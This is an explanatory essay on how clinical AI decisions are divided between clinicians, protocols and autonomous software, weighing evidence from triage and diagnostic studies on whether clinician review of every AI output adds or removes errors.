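# Clinical AI With and Without a Clinician in the Loop, and How Protocols Govern the Handoff

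## What it means for a clinician, a machine or a protocol to decide

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a patient's data to produce something a doctor or nurse would otherwise have had to work out, such as a diagnosis, a dose or the chance that the patient will get worse overnight. Predictive AI estimates the risk of a future event. Generative AI writes text, such as a summary of a long record or a draft reply to a patient's message. In 2021, the code set that US physicians use to report their services had one code for an AI service. By mid-2026, its editors had accepted 43, in fields from cardiology to insulin dosing, according to the American Medical Association's news item *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

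Who decides depends on what has to happen before an AI system's output reaches the patient. A hospital can show a risk score to a doctor, who weighs it against everything else she knows about the patient, or it can let the same score trigger a phone call to the patient without anyone reviewing it first.

In clinical decision support, the software gives information or advice about a particular patient, and a clinician decides what to do. "Human in the loop" describes the same safeguard as a step in the workflow, in which a clinician must approve, change or reject each output before it affects the patient. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a clinician monitors it and can intervene or review the action afterwards. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case.

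The test clearly separates human in the loop from the other two categories. It separates human on the loop from autonomy less clearly, because in both the action can go ahead without anyone's approval. The difference is whether a clinician is watching. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use definitions close to these, but they also count a system as human on the loop when staff review only some of its actions afterward. In such a system, a case that isn't selected gets no more review than it would under full automation. They also point out that automation still leaves work for people. A system that phones patients or reviews charts on its own still passes some cases to staff, under criteria that the hospital should set beforehand.

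Other bodies use these terms differently. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, the classification behind those billing codes, recognizes three levels of "autonomous" software. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject each recommendation, so a product labeled "autonomous" can still have a human in the loop every time. At Level II, the software must leave a reasonable chance to cancel an action before it happens, for instance through an alert. The action goes ahead without approval if nobody cancels it, so by the test above Level II has a human on the loop. Level III software acts and carries on unless a physician intervenes.

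The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society for health data and software professionals, says in its *Proposed Policy Positions* that human in the loop is "widely endorsed but poorly defined". To address this, it distinguishes four loops, ranging from software design to monitoring after deployment. Only the clinical loop, where a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides an output at the point of care, matches the definition given here.

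### Guidelines, protocols and explicit computerized protocols

Clinicians wrote rules for medical decisions long before software could carry them out. A guideline recommends a course of action but is never mandatory. *From evidence to action*, an introduction to guidelines, suggests keeping the word "protocol" for mandatory procedures. People who build protocols for ventilators care more about detail. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* (Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki, 2011) defines a protocol as a document designed to guide decisions in a specific medical situation, and describes most protocols as too imprecise to yield a decision at the bedside. An explicit protocol has enough detail for different clinicians to arrive at the same instruction for the same patient, and an explicit computerized protocol is one that a computer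 runs.

How detailed a protocol is does not determine how binding it is, and only the detail makes its instructions consistent. A hospital can require staff to follow a vague protocol or let them refuse the instructions of a very exact one.

An example from intensive care shows why. A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Staff monitor the patient's oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, usually with a clip on the finger. They can set the oxygen level in the delivered air anywhere from 21%, as in ordinary air, to 100%. A typical rule, according to Jouvet and colleagues, is to increase the oxygen by 10% if saturation is below 88%.

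ARDSnet's *Mechanical Ventilation Protocol Summary* (2008) is a real paper protocol from a US research network on acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. It sets a saturation goal of 88 to 95%, so a clinician has to change the settings for a patient on 40% oxygen whose saturation has dropped to 86%. The protocol includes two alternative ladders of settings, each of which pairs oxygen levels with the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of every breath. If the patient is on the lowest pressure, the next step on one ladder is to raise the pressure and keep the oxygen at 40%. The other ladder pairs 40% oxygen with a pressure almost three times the lowest. Clinicians need only "consider" such combinations, which are "not required", so a clinician who ignores both ladders and raises the oxygen to 50% is also following the protocol. Three clinicians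 could therefore choose three different settings for the same patient and all comply with the protocol.

Other lines on the same card are fully explicit, such as the formula for predicted body weight from height and sex, and the target breath of 6 millilitres per kilogram of that weight. For a man 70 inches tall, a clinician and a machine would both calculate a weight of 73 kilograms and a breath of 438 millilitres.

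A formula can be written on paper, but a rule with many branches is hard to follow that way, and even the one-line oxygen rule has several. Raising the oxygen "by 10%" could mean going from 40% to 50% or from 40% to 44%. Jouvet and colleagues note that a computerized protocol has to define how often the oxygen can change, by how much, and what to do if saturation is still low when the patient is already on 100%. It also needs a rule for which readings to trust, because a loose finger clip can produce a false low. One commercial program they describe, for weaning children off the ventilator, averages its breathing measurements over two minutes before using them. The ventilator's other settings each have their own branches, and only a computer can keep track of them all.

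Detailed protocols make clinical decisions replicable. In *Enabling a learning healthcare system with automated computer protocols* (2021), Morris, Stagg and colleagues define replicability as different clinicians coming to the same decision and action when they have the same patient information and context. They argue that most decision-support tools fall short of this because clinicians must fill in missing logic themselves. Care can still be individual, because the rules respond to each patient's own measurements and give different instructions to patients who differ.

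A protocol can make decisions consistent without making them correct. If 88% is the wrong threshold, every clinician who uses the protocol will make the same mistake. Jouvet and colleagues identify agreement on the medical knowledge as the major limitation on building these protocols. Most current clinical AI is not an explicit protocol. Developers fit a model to past cases or to huge amounts of text, and no one writes down the rule it applies. A generative model can also return different answers when run twice on the same patient.

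### The oxygen rule in four arrangements

Suppose the clinicians have agreed to raise the oxygen by ten percentage points if saturation is below 88%. At three in the morning, a patient on 40% oxygen has a saturation reading of 86%.

Even when a written rule settles the decision, there may be a delay, because a nurse has to notice the number, recall the rule and turn the dial. *Radiology-to-Surgical Consultation Timing for Suspected Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* measured this kind of delay for a different step, the call to a surgeon after a scan shows appendicitis. The decision was already almost automatic, with 99.8% of positive scans leading to a surgical evaluation, but the median delay was still half an hour. The study treats protocols and automation as complements, because automation removes the dependence on someone noticing and the protocol defines who responds and how.

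A computer can read the saturation, apply the rule and display a recommendation to raise the oxygen to 50%, which the nurse accepts or rejects. This is clinical decision support with a human in the loop, and engineers call it open loop. The loop is the circuit in which a sensor measures the patient, a setting changes, the patient responds and the sensor measures again. In open loop, a person decides whether to make the change the computer recommends. The nurse may see that the sensor clip has slipped and reject the recommendation. If she is busy with another patient, the oxygen stays at 40%.

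In a closed loop, the computer makes the change itself. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), design advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines such machines as ones that use feedback from sensors on the patient to adjust a treatment automatically. Here the ventilator goes to 50% and sounds an alarm, and the nurse, who is now on the loop, can turn it back down. Clinicians have also shaped the action in advance. The closed-loop programs that Jouvet and colleagues describe change settings only within the alarm limits prescribed on the ventilator, and stop rules interrupt the programs in situations such as missing measurements.

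The last arrangement removes the alarm and the bedside check, which makes the system autonomous. The ventilator raises the oxygen and lowers it again when saturation recovers, and no clinician reviews either change, though someone may audit the machine's overall record once a month. This way of running a ventilator is hypothetical here, since the closed-loop weaning program for children that Jouvet and colleagues describe in most detail runs under caregivers' supervision.

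The rule gives 50% for this patient in all three computerized versions. The patient's outcome may still differ between them, because the nurse can catch a bad reading, miss a good recommendation or arrive late. "Closed loop" means that the machine turns the dial, whether or not anyone is watching, so the ventilator with an alarm and the unwatched one are both closed-loop.

A single device can make some decisions itself and leave others to staff. The weaning program SmartCare/PS adjusts the level of breathing support by itself, but when the patient seems ready to come off the ventilator, it only recommends this to staff. It therefore makes more sense to ask who makes each decision than who controls the machine as a whole. The answer can also change over a product's life. Developers usually start a rule in open loop and close the loop after extensive testing, some of it on simulated patients.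 *Simulations for Mechanical Ventilation in Children* (Flechelles, Ho and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator that can run through 24 hours in two minutes, which helps in testing rules that may apply only a few times a day.

### Errors, confidence and handoffs

A test's sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test for it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test flags 45 of the 50 people with the disease and 95 of the 950 without it, so about two in three of its alarms are false. Anyone who reviews the alarms of a good test for a rare disease will spend most of that time on healthy people.

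A confidence score is a number that the AI attaches to a single output to estimate how likely that output is to be right. A hospital can set a threshold, let outputs above it go ahead and send the rest to a clinician. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a variant for a small diagnostic model that runs on local computers. When the model is ready to submit a diagnosis, the system hides the diagnosis and its reasoning, then runs the same model again to rate, on a five-level scale, whether the clinical evidence collected is enough to support a diagnosis. This score rates the evidence rather than the answer, but it serves the same purpose. The threshold is set using local cases before deployment and then stays fixed. If the accepted cases do not meet the clinical target with a statistical margin, even when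 the system runs each case five times and checks for consistency, every case goes to a clinician. Poursoltan and colleagues note that some predictive models can also return "I don't know" when their training data represent a patient too poorly.

An override is a clinician's rejection of an AI output, whether the output was right or wrong. The nurse who spots the slipped clip has overridden the recommendation, and so has a nurse who dismisses every recommendation out of habit. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the AI's mistakes. In one study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, AI models and hospital staff both extracted quality measures from records, and human error caused nearly half of their disagreements.

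A handoff is the transfer of authority over a decision between clinician and machine, in either direction. A hand-back is a handoff from an autonomous system to a clinician, usually because the system has reached its limits. For example, a hand-back occurs when a ventilator loses the saturation signal and stops adjusting the oxygen. It works only if someone is there to take over. Delegation criteria are the written rules that send a case to the AI alone, the clinician alone, or both together, and they can include a confidence threshold.

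### Three positions

One position is that physicians "have to be in the loop", as the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). In its full form, this means that a clinician reviews every decision, with the help of explanations from the software. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA opinion piece by former White House health policy adviser Zeke Emanuel and co-authors, argues that in cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians do, whether or not they use AI. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* takes a third position, that hospitals should use a written protocol to assign each task to the machine, the clinician or both, according to the task's risk and how easily someone can verify the result.

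Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether clinicians who review AI outputs remove more errors than they add, and how well the systems that already act alone have performed. Reviewing clinicians are subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, and it is disputed whether explanations help them notice the errors. Even with good answers to both questions, a hospital or regulator would still have to work out how to withdraw review safely. Deskilling, the loss of unaided skill through reliance on a machine, may meanwhile be making clinicians less able to take a case back. Someone must also be responsible when a patient is harmed and no clinician made the decision.

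## The case for a clinician who reviews every decision

The medical societies that want physicians to stay in charge don't claim that physicians must do every task. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) accepts that technology, other staff and patients can take on some of the work. It lists five responsibilities that remain the physician's: keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and preparing the next generation. Clinical judgment is the most relevant to review. A physician has to weigh the evidence, the competing risks and the patient's goals, and so supply "the synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot".

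The American College of Physicians (ACP), the society for specialists in internal medicine, has taken a similar position for two years. ACP (2024) recommended that AI enhance human intelligence and not replace physicians' decisions. In an ethics paper announced in August, ACP (2026) credits AI with improving efficiency and quality. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), ACP also argues in that paper that independent clinical judgment should govern how physicians use AI, and warns about deskilling.

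Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), predicts that AI-aided physicians will be the highest tier of care and AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class", according to the summary of his book *A Giant Leap* in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. In UCSF Magazine's *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?*, he says judgment is one of the biggest hurdles in training AI, "and I don't think we're there yet". He also hopes, in an interview with Health Populi (2026), that AI will clear away the typing and box-checking that now come between doctor and patient. His ranking still leaves room for AI that works alone. In SF Senior Beat's *Robert Wachter, the doctor who is pioneering the use of artificial intelligence*, he is sure that AI will replace some radiologists and pathologists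 within five to ten years, and he expects it to substitute for some primary care doctors.

### Two sets of errors

A clinician's review helps only if she and the AI system make mistakes on different cases. Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, for 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong. A clinician working alone would get 150 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong for only 15 patients. They disagree on 220 patients, with the clinician right for 85 of them and the AI right for 135. A clinician who settled every disagreement correctly would cut the AI's 100 errors to 15, even though she makes more errors than the AI when working alone.

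But she doesn't know which of them is right when they disagree. If she always trusts her own judgment, the errors rise to 150. To make fewer errors than the AI alone, she has to settle more than 135 of the 220 disagreements correctly, or about 61%. If they both misjudge the same faint fractures, so that both are wrong about 60 patients, she has to settle more than 69% of disagreements correctly, and even settling all of them correctly would remove only 40 of the AI's errors.

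The case for having a clinician review every decision depends on clinicians making different mistakes from the AI and being able to tell when it is wrong. Automation bias casts doubt on the second condition. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) got more answers right with AI help, but also relied on it when it was wrong. The best-known evidence for the first condition comes from a chatbot that patients use without a clinician.

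### ChatGPT Health and its retests

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on health, including how urgently to seek care (triage). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the launch, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion, such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor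 within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers from clinical guidelines.

The chatbot did best in the middle of the urgency range. In cases with only one correct level, it chose that level in 93% of responses for patients who could wait weeks, but in only 48% for emergencies. In 33 of 64 emergency responses, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also told many patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it never sent them to the emergency department.

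Those 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes about severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, the chatbot missed no emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing, and that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients it missed. If so, clinicians and the chatbot make different errors. But the researchers did not have clinicians triage the same vignettes from scratch, so this comparison relies on the answer key.

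Another failure, which is easier to judge, involved a patient with suicidal thoughts. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only the patient's symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Normal results don't make a suicidal patient safer, and a clinician reading the conversation would be unlikely to think they do.

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect typical use of ChatGPT Health and that it continuously updates the model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on the baseline versions of the same 60 vignettes: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged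 the emergency in 8 of 48 responses, or 17%. The fair comparison is with ChatGPT Health's rate of one in four on the same baseline vignettes, rather than 52%.

The under-triage rate also depended heavily on how the models had to answer. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply in prose, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter, it was 21%. Every under-triaged prose answer was just one level too low. Typically, the model told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The effect was reversed in an asthma case that the researchers wrote, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 letter answers and in all 25 prose answers.

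All eight misses with the original prompt came from the asthma patient described by symptoms alone, and the physician who audited a sample of answers did not agree that the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department at once. That disagreement weakens the 52% figure, and also the idea that a reviewer would have caught the error, since this physician might well have approved the chatbot's advice.

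Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, GPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found the opposite fault in GPT-5.4, which caught all 28 emergencies but put only 20 of 84 less urgent cases at the right level. The rate and type of error vary by model, so a reviewer would have different work to do with each.

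### What the record leaves out

A clinician in the room can see that the patient is grey and sweating, or that her husband is answering all the questions, while software has only what someone typed or a sensor recorded. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, revealing each case in stages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. Clinicians use that list to decide what to ask and test next.

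The clearest evidence on missing context comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined themselves in up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based it on. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website.

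When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right action in 56%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in less than 45%. People without chatbots did significantly better at naming conditions than the people who used them, and about as well at choosing what to do.

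The transcripts show that the models' knowledge was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, users failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were right. The users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

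One scenario described bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told a participant who wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly to get emergency care. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* recounts that another participant, who called it a "terrible headache," was advised to rest in a dark, quiet room, which could have been fatal. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean says in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). A doctor would ask whether the headache had come on suddenly. Bean and colleagues write that doctors ask questions in medical interviews because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

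The trial is strong evidence that patients don't automatically benefit from a model's medical knowledge, but it is weaker evidence for clinician review, because no group in it had a clinician. A chatbot that asked better questions might close much of the gap. The trial used models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer models and real users. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. When the researchers had an AI play the patients, it named relevant conditions in 61% of cases, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

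An AI model can also be given some of the context. In 1,000 simulated cases, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* found that adding the triage conversation to the structured data cut GPT-5.2's under-triage by about 80%. The clinician's advantage is therefore largest when nobody has yet asked for the relevant information or recorded it.

### Checking the reasoning and answering for it

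A bare recommendation to see a doctor within two days gives a reviewer little to check. The explanations in the ChatGPT Health study give her much more. For the asthma patient, the chatbot described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but then discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". A clinician who reads this can see where the chatbot discounted the sign and disagree with that step, even if she has no firm view yet on the conclusion.

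Professional societies therefore want clinical AI to provide explanations. AMIA's minimum requirements include an explanation from the system and review of that explanation by humans, not by a second AI alone. The AMA's policy, described in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, calls for standards on evidence attribution, which means showing the sources behind a recommendation. Both positions assume that the stated reasons help clinicians tell good advice from bad, which experiments can test.

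The last argument is that someone has to be able to explain a decision, change it and take responsibility for it. This would hold even if the software made fewer errors than physicians. A patient may want to know why she is getting one drug and not another, say that she cares more about staying alert than about living longer, and come back to the same person if the treatment goes badly. The AMA's John Whyte appeals to this need when he asks in Axios whether anyone with chest pain really wants a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He also doubts that performing a diagnostic test is practicing medicine.

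This argument supports having a physician who considers the case and reaches her own judgment. It gives much less support to having one who signs forty outputs an hour, because the patient can then complain to a named physician, but no clinician has thought about the patient's case.

### Better steps and better outcomes

Sumant Ranji, a UCSF physician who directs quality improvement in hospital medicine at Zuckerberg San Francisco General, questions how researchers measure better care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, his reply to the JAMA essay, he starts from a standard scheme that divides the quality of care into structures (what a clinic has), processes (what its staff do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals spent decades improving processes because they were easy to measure, and learned that doing so did not necessarily improve care.

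Many studies in which AI beats physicians measure processes, such as choosing tests or making a diagnosis, and often use simulated patients. Ranji cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI advice improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. He wants studies to compare real outcomes, patients' experience and unintended harm before AI alone replaces clinicians, whether or not those clinicians work with AI.

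This is a good argument for caution, but not for clinician review in particular. The Kenyan clinicians had AI help, so their trial is also evidence against assuming that AI-aided physicians give better care. The ChatGPT Health and Bean studies used written scenarios and measured no patient outcomes either. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, an earlier comment on those two studies, states that human clinicians currently have the advantage in real-world triage, but neither study gave clinicians the same test.

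### Why AMIA wants four loops

AMIA supports keeping humans in charge of final clinical choices, but says that having a clinician check the output is not enough. Clinicians train for years in medicine but not in computation, and they have limited information about the system they are using. AMIA therefore wants people with the right expertise and the power to make changes to be involved at four points.

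In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build the tool and keep refining it. The clinical loop covers the clinician's review at the point of care, as well as who enters the prompt, who receives and interprets the output, and how the software presents it. In the governance loop, an institution decides which tools to deploy and where, who approves them, what evidence they need and which trade-offs are acceptable. In the learning loop, after deployment, people monitor performance, audit accuracy and fairness, manage updates and take responsibility when the model changes.

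The triage studies show why the clinical loop needs the others. A doctor who reviews one asthma patient sees one recommendation, which she might find defensible. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the asthma case repeatedly, which is how they found that 28 of 32 responses fell short of the emergency level. A doctor also couldn't tell from a single conversation that adding normal blood tests makes the crisis banner disappear. Tests like these belong in the governance loop, before anyone relies on the tool. Getting a chatbot to ask whether a headache came on suddenly is a job for the design loop. And if OpenAI keeps updating its model, somebody in the learning loop has to repeat the tests, because the January results describe the model as it was then.

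AMIA also asks for each tool to have something like a drug label that lists the uses it suits, the uses it doesn't, and information about its training data. A reviewer who knew that a tool was weak on worsening asthma would know to review those cases more slowly.

AMIA's other principle is that the need for human oversight rises with the potential for harm. It would put fully autonomous systems under the strictest regulation and generally regards software that works through a clinician as lower risk. A rule that a clinician must review every decision doesn't fit this principle well, because it requires the same review for a repeat order of skin cream as for a dose of chemotherapy.

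## The case for full automation in defined tasks

If a hospital finds it wasteful to have a doctor review every repeat order of skin cream, it could let software handle those orders alone. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues for going much further. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler of the University of Pennsylvania, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and his son Neal Khosla, who runs a virtual primary care company.

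They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while reliance on it may erode physicians' skills. Once AI alone is consistently better than a physician alone, they say, physician supervision will probably make the results worse. They conclude that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030" (quoted in Axios).

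The claim doesn't extend to surgery or delivering babies, which current robots can't do on their own, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). It also excludes radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

### AMIE's 159 simulated patients

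Much of the evidence on questioning and treating patients comes from AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system that interviews patients by text. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians. Trained actors played 159 patients. For each patient, an actor had one chat with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each chat, AMIE or the physician listed possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. Three specialists graded each case and rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures.

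A JAMA article reports that AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of encounters and the physicians in 37%, according to epocrates. Licensed physicians are unlikely to choose the wrong treatment for almost two in three of their own patients, so the format probably held them back. They were typing in a live chat, which few doctors use for consultations, and Tu and colleagues warn that the study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine. AMIE also wrote longer replies, and the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* acknowledges that AMIE's distinctive style limited how blind the graders could be. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) moved the comparison to video, though still with actors.

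Emanuel and Baker-Butler also see the study as proof that AI is better at taking a patient's history. In a reply to Robert Wachter, published in his *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), they cite specialists' ratings of how well each side drew out the patient's complaint. The ratings were favorable in 97% of encounters for AMIE and 50% for physicians. Tu and colleagues tested this more directly by giving AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' chats. AMIE diagnosed about as accurately from those transcripts as from its own chats, and more accurately than the physicians had. The physicians had therefore obtained equally useful information, and AMIE had interpreted it better. This supports the claim that AI is better at diagnosis, but not the claim that it is better at taking a history.

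AMIE was also not significantly better at recommending when to move a patient to a video or in-person visit. An autonomous system needs that skill to hand patients back to a clinician at the right time.

### o3 and the *New England Journal* cases

The main diagnostic result comes from *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), which tested OpenAI's o3 model on 377 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2015. Each involved a real patient and was written up as a puzzle for an expert to solve. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases and included it in its top ten in 84%.

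The JAMA paper compares that 60% with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians in an earlier study by McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*. Those physicians worked on 302 cases from the same series, some of them older than any that o3 received. They answered each case first from memory, and some then searched the internet or other references. The 15.9% appears to be their score from memory. Buckley and colleagues use the score with search, 24%, so o3 was right about two and a half times as often as the physicians. Nearly half of the 302 cases were from outside internal medicine, so this is a comparison with generalists and is little evidence of how o3 would do against the right specialist.

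The model also depended on information clinicians had already collected. When Buckley and colleagues revealed the cases in stages, o3's list included the correct diagnosis in only 27% of cases after the first stage. When they removed the text and left only images and tables, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 19% of cases. They warn that careless use of these teaching cases can overstate what AI would achieve with real patients.

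*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that had to request findings and tests from a "gatekeeper" program. The gatekeeper held the case and generated fictitious but plausible results for tests that the published case did not include. On 56 cases, the system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost, according to Medical Economics. The physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, a restriction few doctors face at work.

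### Real patients at an urgent care clinic

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied real visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic that uses software from K Health. The software asks a patient about 25 questions in five minutes and reads the medical record. If its confidence is high enough, it recommends a diagnosis and treatment before the physician joins. In 461 visits, experts rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%, according to epocrates. The AI did better in 20.8% of cases and the physicians in 11.3%, and they tied in the rest.

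The 461 visits were the easier part of the clinic's work. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, traces how the researchers selected them from 1,023 visits. They kept 733 with common complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and dropped 94 of those because of incomplete records. In 133 of the remaining 639, or 21%, the AI was not confident enough to advise. That left 506 visits, about half the original number, and the researchers excluded another 45 in which the patient saw a clinician who was not a physician. A reader commented under Shahriar's article that doctors would also look very good if they could skip the cases they were unsure about.

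That comment is a good reply to the claim that AI is better than doctors in general. It is a weaker argument against automation, because it is sensible for a system to decline one case in five and leave those patients to a physician.

The grading is a bigger problem. The experts knew which recommendations came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. The AI and the physician disagreed in 199 visits, and in 114 of those the first two experts' ratings differed so much that a third expert had to join. Bias in the grading could explain much of the AI's ten-point lead. The study also can't show what clinician review adds or removes, because the physicians "may or may not have viewed" the AI's advice, as Zeltzer and colleagues put it. Emanuel and Baker-Butler still use it as evidence against review, because physicians with access to that advice did worse than the AI.

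### Whether the gap will widen

All of these systems are now out of date. Google built the original AMIE on its PaLM 2 model and has since moved it to Gemini 2.5. OpenAI has released several stronger models since o3, and K Health's software dates from before April 2025. The JAMA paper therefore treats the published results as a minimum. There is good evidence for this in diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6% of 70 *New England Journal* cases, compared with 72.9% for the older GPT-4 on the same cases. Buckley and colleagues later gave GPT-5.4 doctors' letters about patients whose illnesses had gone undiagnosed despite extensive testing. The model named the specific disease or gene in 13 of the 26 cases that a specialist network had solved.

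Newer systems also do well at managing chronic disease. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) tested a new version of AMIE on treatment over several visits. Across 100 simulated patients, AMIE matched and sometimes outperformed 21 primary care physicians, according to Science Media Centre España's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*.

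The JAMA paper dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, according to epocrates. It is consistent to count an old model's good results and discount its bad ones if newer models are better at the task, but they aren't better at every task. GPT-5.4 can name rare diseases, yet in the psychiatric triage test it assigned the wrong triage level to most of the less urgent cases.

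### How a supervisor can add errors

In Southwick's (2026) interview *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel argues that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrides it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. Such a system makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who catches all 10 but also changes one in every 500 correct answers adds about 20 new errors, twice as many as the AI would have made alone.

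Review reduces the total number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors still reduces the total as long as they change fewer than one in eight correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the limit for the same reviewer is about one in 2,000.

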